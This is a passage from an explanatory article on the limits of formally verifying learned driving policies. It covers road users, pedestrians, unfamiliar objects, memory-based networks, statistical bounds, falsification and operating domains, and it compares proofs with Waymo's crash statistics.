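4. Faster solvers and computers will keep raising the number of cells that a verifier can check.

These premises are fairly plausible for an aircraft landing on a known runway, but much less so for a car in city traffic.

### Other road users

Engineers can list the variables that matter in a landing before the proof begins. DaRePC, the perception-contract method, used six state variables for its aircraft and also included the lighting conditions. The runway stays still, and air traffic control keeps other aircraft off it.

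A car in a city has no fixed list of state variables. Describing another road user takes at least four numbers: two for position, one for speed and one for direction of travel. With ten intervals per variable, each additional road user makes the grid 10,000 times larger. Road users also come and go, so the model has to cover every possible number of them, up to some limit.

Checking the car against one road user at a time would avoid this growth, but it could miss collisions because the policy reacts to the whole scene. With ten others on the road, the verifier would solve ten problems with eight variables each instead of one problem with 44. But the car might swerve around a cyclist and hit a van, a failure that neither check would find. To stay sound, each check would have to allow for any action that the missing road users might provoke, and few policies would pass. Marzari and colleagues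 describe a similar open question about when checking each learned agent in a team separately guarantees that the whole team is safe.

### What a pedestrian might do

A pedestrian's position and speed do not reveal what the pedestrian intends to do next. A verifier can allow for every physically possible movement, which is sound but often too strict.

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 6.25 metres to stop. A pedestrian stands 6 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the side of the car's path. If the pedestrian starts walking towards the path at 2 metres per second just as the car starts to brake, they reach the path after 0.75 seconds. By then the car is 0.75 metres away and still moving at 4 metres per second, so it needs another metre to stop. Unless the car can also swerve, braking can't rule out a collision.

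A policy that drives at this speed past people on the pavement will therefore fail the check. The verifier can assume that pedestrians do not step out so suddenly, but then the proof does not cover those who do. The corresponding assumption is more credible on a runway because the airport can enforce it with fences and traffic control.

### Weather and unfamiliar objects

A verifier can treat the height of the sun or the density of fog as an extra variable and split its range.

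Unfamiliar objects are harder to include. The verifier could represent a mattress in the road by its position and size, but it would also need a model of how the mattress might look to the camera. If the surrogate allows an object to have any appearance, it must also allow a blocked road that looks exactly like a clear one. A policy that receives only the current image would have to act the same way on both roads, so it could be safe only by never driving forward.

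The surrogate therefore has to restrict what objects can look like. Any such restriction is an assumption about the world that observations can support but calculation cannot prove. A runway surrogate also relies on such an assumption, although engineers have far fewer kinds of scene to photograph and test.

### How much would faster computers help?

At ten intervals per variable, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle three more variables in the same time, which is too few to describe one more road user. Certificates and other methods that exploit a problem's structure could help more, but they still need a model of the scene.

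In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) suggests that a language model could write the missing model. When an agent meets something new, the language model would describe the surroundings as a short program, and a verifier would check the program against the safety requirement. The agent would then gather more data, and the cycle would repeat. This might produce models faster than engineers can write them. However, the verifier would prove only that the program meets the requirement, not that it describes the street correctly.

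### Policies with memory

A car has to keep track of a child who disappears behind a parked van. A recurrent network does this with a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. The same image can then lead to different actions depending on earlier images, so each cell has to cover a range of hidden states as well as physical ones. With four physical variables and 64 hidden numbers, the closed loop has 68 variables.

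These variables do not all vary freely, because only some hidden states can result from a real history. Suppose a car moves 1 to 2 metres closer to an obstacle at each step and is now 10 metres away. Its memory stores the previous distance, which must be between 11 and 12 metres, and the distance before that, which must be between 12 and 14 metres. A verifier that bounds the two numbers separately also allows both to be 12, as if the car had stood still for a step. If the policy would accelerate in that case, the verifier raises a false alarm.

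Here the verifier could add the condition that the two distances differ by 1 to 2 metres, but the numbers in a trained network's hidden state usually have no such obvious meaning. Marzari and colleagues explain that standard methods cannot determine which hidden states are possible, so they produce false alarms or overly cautious results. Earlier work either turned the network into a finite-state machine or assumed that the dynamics were known, and the number of abstract states can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden state or the length of the run.

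Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, can use a long series of past observations. Attention combines these observations using weights, which come from a softmax applied to products of computed quantities. Splitting can make a ReLU exactly linear, but it can only tighten the bounds on a softmax or a product.

The history is also difficult to represent. If a policy looks back over 100 images, the verifier has to bound 100 related sets of images. Treating them as independent would allow impossible histories in which the car jumps from street to street. None of the three multi-step methods in the survey's table covers recurrent networks or transformers. Marzari and colleagues conclude that verifying these policies is a conceptual problem as well as a scaling one.

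### Which obstacles are matters of principle?

Attention is mainly an engineering problem. Verifiers can already bound the outputs of small attention networks that read a single image, though slowly. Hidden states may also be manageable, because a proof needs only an over-approximation of the possible states that is tight enough to exclude the false alarms.

Exponential growth is partly inherent to the problem, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, but a particular policy may have enough structure to make its proof short.

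No proof can show, even in principle, that the surrogate model of the world includes every scene the car will meet. Splitting could therefore cover an agent in a city only under stated assumptions about what the city contains.

### Bounds from sampled runs

Researchers can avoid modelling the scene by running the policy many times and counting the failures. If 1,000 independent runs are all safe, the true probability of failure is below 0.69% with 99.9% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million with the same confidence takes about 6.9 million safe runs.

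*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that a run breaks a safety rule. These bounds are "probably approximately correct", meaning they allow some failures and have a small chance of being wrong. The method needs no description of the dynamics, and the paper applies it to policies that act on images. But the method assumes that the sampled runs have the same distribution as runs after deployment, and that every permitted starting state is safe.

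The researchers also used the bounds to guide further training. They looked for situations that the stricter estimate of the safe region excluded but the looser one included, then trained the policy on starting states likely to lead there. With 1,000 sampled runs, the results were:

| Task | Bounds before further training | Bounds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.21 to 0.48 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
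| Ant, a simulated four-legged robot | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.09 to 0.18 |

An upper bound of 15% on the failure probability is far too high for a car. The published bounds may also be too low, because the simplified formula behind them appears to omit a term. If the certificate has one adjustable parameter and no run fails, the formula gives a bound of zero for any number of runs, but the theorem it comes from gives 0.69% for 1,000 runs.

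The assumption about the data is hard to meet in a city. If a hazard appears on one trip in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 trips has about a 1% chance of including it. The bound still holds for the average trip, but it gives little information about what the car does when the hazard appears.

### Searching for failures that an abstraction missed

*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) builds an abstraction from recorded runs by grouping similar states and estimating the transition probabilities between groups. It then checks the abstraction with the model checker Storm. If Storm finds no violation, the method searches for one in simulation, starting from states with a high predicted risk and altering them to reach situations that the recorded data cover poorly.

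The abstraction includes only moves that appear in the data, so it is not an over-approximation, and a pass from Storm does not prove safety. Le and colleagues claim instead that the full method misses an existing violation with probability at most δ. This claim depends on three assumptions:

- Every unsafe run either appears in the abstraction or starts in a group that the method has marked as high-risk.
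- The predicted risk is accurate to within a fixed error for every state and action.
- The method recognises situations outside the recorded data, with a probability of at most δ of failing to do so.

The first two assume much of what a safety proof would have to establish. The experiments also show that the abstraction can miss many violations. On two navigation tasks, the researchers added a shield, which switches to a more cautious policy when the predicted risk is high. With the shield, Storm found no violations, but the search found 63 on one task and 57 on the other, down from 94 and 86 without it. The search counts a violation when the predicted risk passes a threshold, so some of these might not have led to a real failure.

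Falsification is still useful for finding faults before deployment, but this version cannot yet build its abstraction from images.

### Proofs within an operating domain

Another option is to prove safety only for a stated operating domain, a list of conditions under which the system may run. For a landing system, the domain might specify one runway, daylight, and limits on fog and crosswind. A runtime monitor checks these conditions and switches to a fallback if they stop holding.

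The data used to build the model must represent the whole domain. The monitor must also detect in time when the system is leaving that domain, and the fallback must be safe from wherever the system is at that moment. An aircraft can often abandon a landing and climb away. A car can stop, but this may be dangerous in a junction or a fast lane.

A monitor can measure some conditions directly, such as fog and crosswind at an airport, but recognising an unfamiliar object in a street is itself a perception problem. Proving that the monitor always recognises such objects would require the same missing model of what they look like.

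Delgrange proposes updating the certified region as data arrive. In one example, a warehouse robot finds a shortcut that it rarely used in training. Its learned model predicts that the route is safe, but only because the training data include none of the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has enough data. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the idea.

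### Controllers designed around perception error

In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) design a controller that allows for perception errors from the start, instead of verifying a finished policy. A pre-trained image network and a learned projection reduce each image to a few numbers that should match a linear function of the physical state. The researchers measure the mismatch on sample images and fit a formula that bounds it in each state. They then optimise the planned route and the controller's corrections together, so that the system stays within its limits for every error the bound allows.

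The method does not split the state space into cells, and it took 3.6 seconds to plan a route for a simulated car with four state variables. The route avoided an area where the camera's view was obscured, because errors there would be larger.

The guarantee covers a fixed number of steps and holds only if the bounds on the perception error, the disturbances and the error in the approximate dynamics are all correct. Leeman and colleagues fit the perception bound to data, allowing some outliers, and say it is most reliable near that data. With 500 calibration images, the bound covered the error in 99% of test states. If errors at different steps were independent, a 30-step run would stay within a bound with 99% coverage at every step only 74% of the time.

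Most errors outside the bound do not cause a failure. In simulation, the car broke a constraint in 1.6% of 750 runs, compared with 6.5% for a controller that planned as if its observations were perfect. A simulated quadrotor with ten state variables and an onboard camera broke none in 750 runs, and a real wheeled robot completed three runs safely in an office. The researchers also controlled a simulated humanoid with 59 state variables, but without a camera.

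A new environment requires new calibration data. For one office or runway, engineers can collect images throughout the area. In a city, they would also have to sample the changing combinations of people, vehicles and objects.

### What a crash record measures

Driverless taxis already operate in cities, and the public evidence for their safety is mainly statistical. Waymo, whose cars combine cameras with laser and radar sensors, compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

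| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The counts include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. The company adjusts the human injury rate upwards to account for crashes that drivers do not report to the police. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drove only on urban roads the company had mapped in advance.

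Independent research supports the overall result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. The study found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS warns that other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so researchers cannot calculate their crash rates.

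A crash rate measures how often failures happened under the conditions the cars met, while a proof establishes whether any failure, or too high a probability of failure, is possible under the conditions in its model. Suppose a car always has an injury crash when it meets a certain object, which appears once every 50 million miles. This would add only 0.02 injury crashes per million miles, so the cars would still look much safer than human drivers. A strict safety proof would fail if its model included the object. If the model left the object out, the proof could succeed even though the cars would have about five such crashes in 271 million miles.

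The crash record also combines different versions of the software, whereas a proof applies to one version and can be completed before anyone rides in the car. Waymo says its crash data do not determine whether a new version is "safe enough". The company decides that before release through a safety case, a structured argument that uses test results and other evidence to show that the remaining risk is reasonable. A proof about part of the system could contribute to such an argument, provided the safety case also justified the proof's assumptions.
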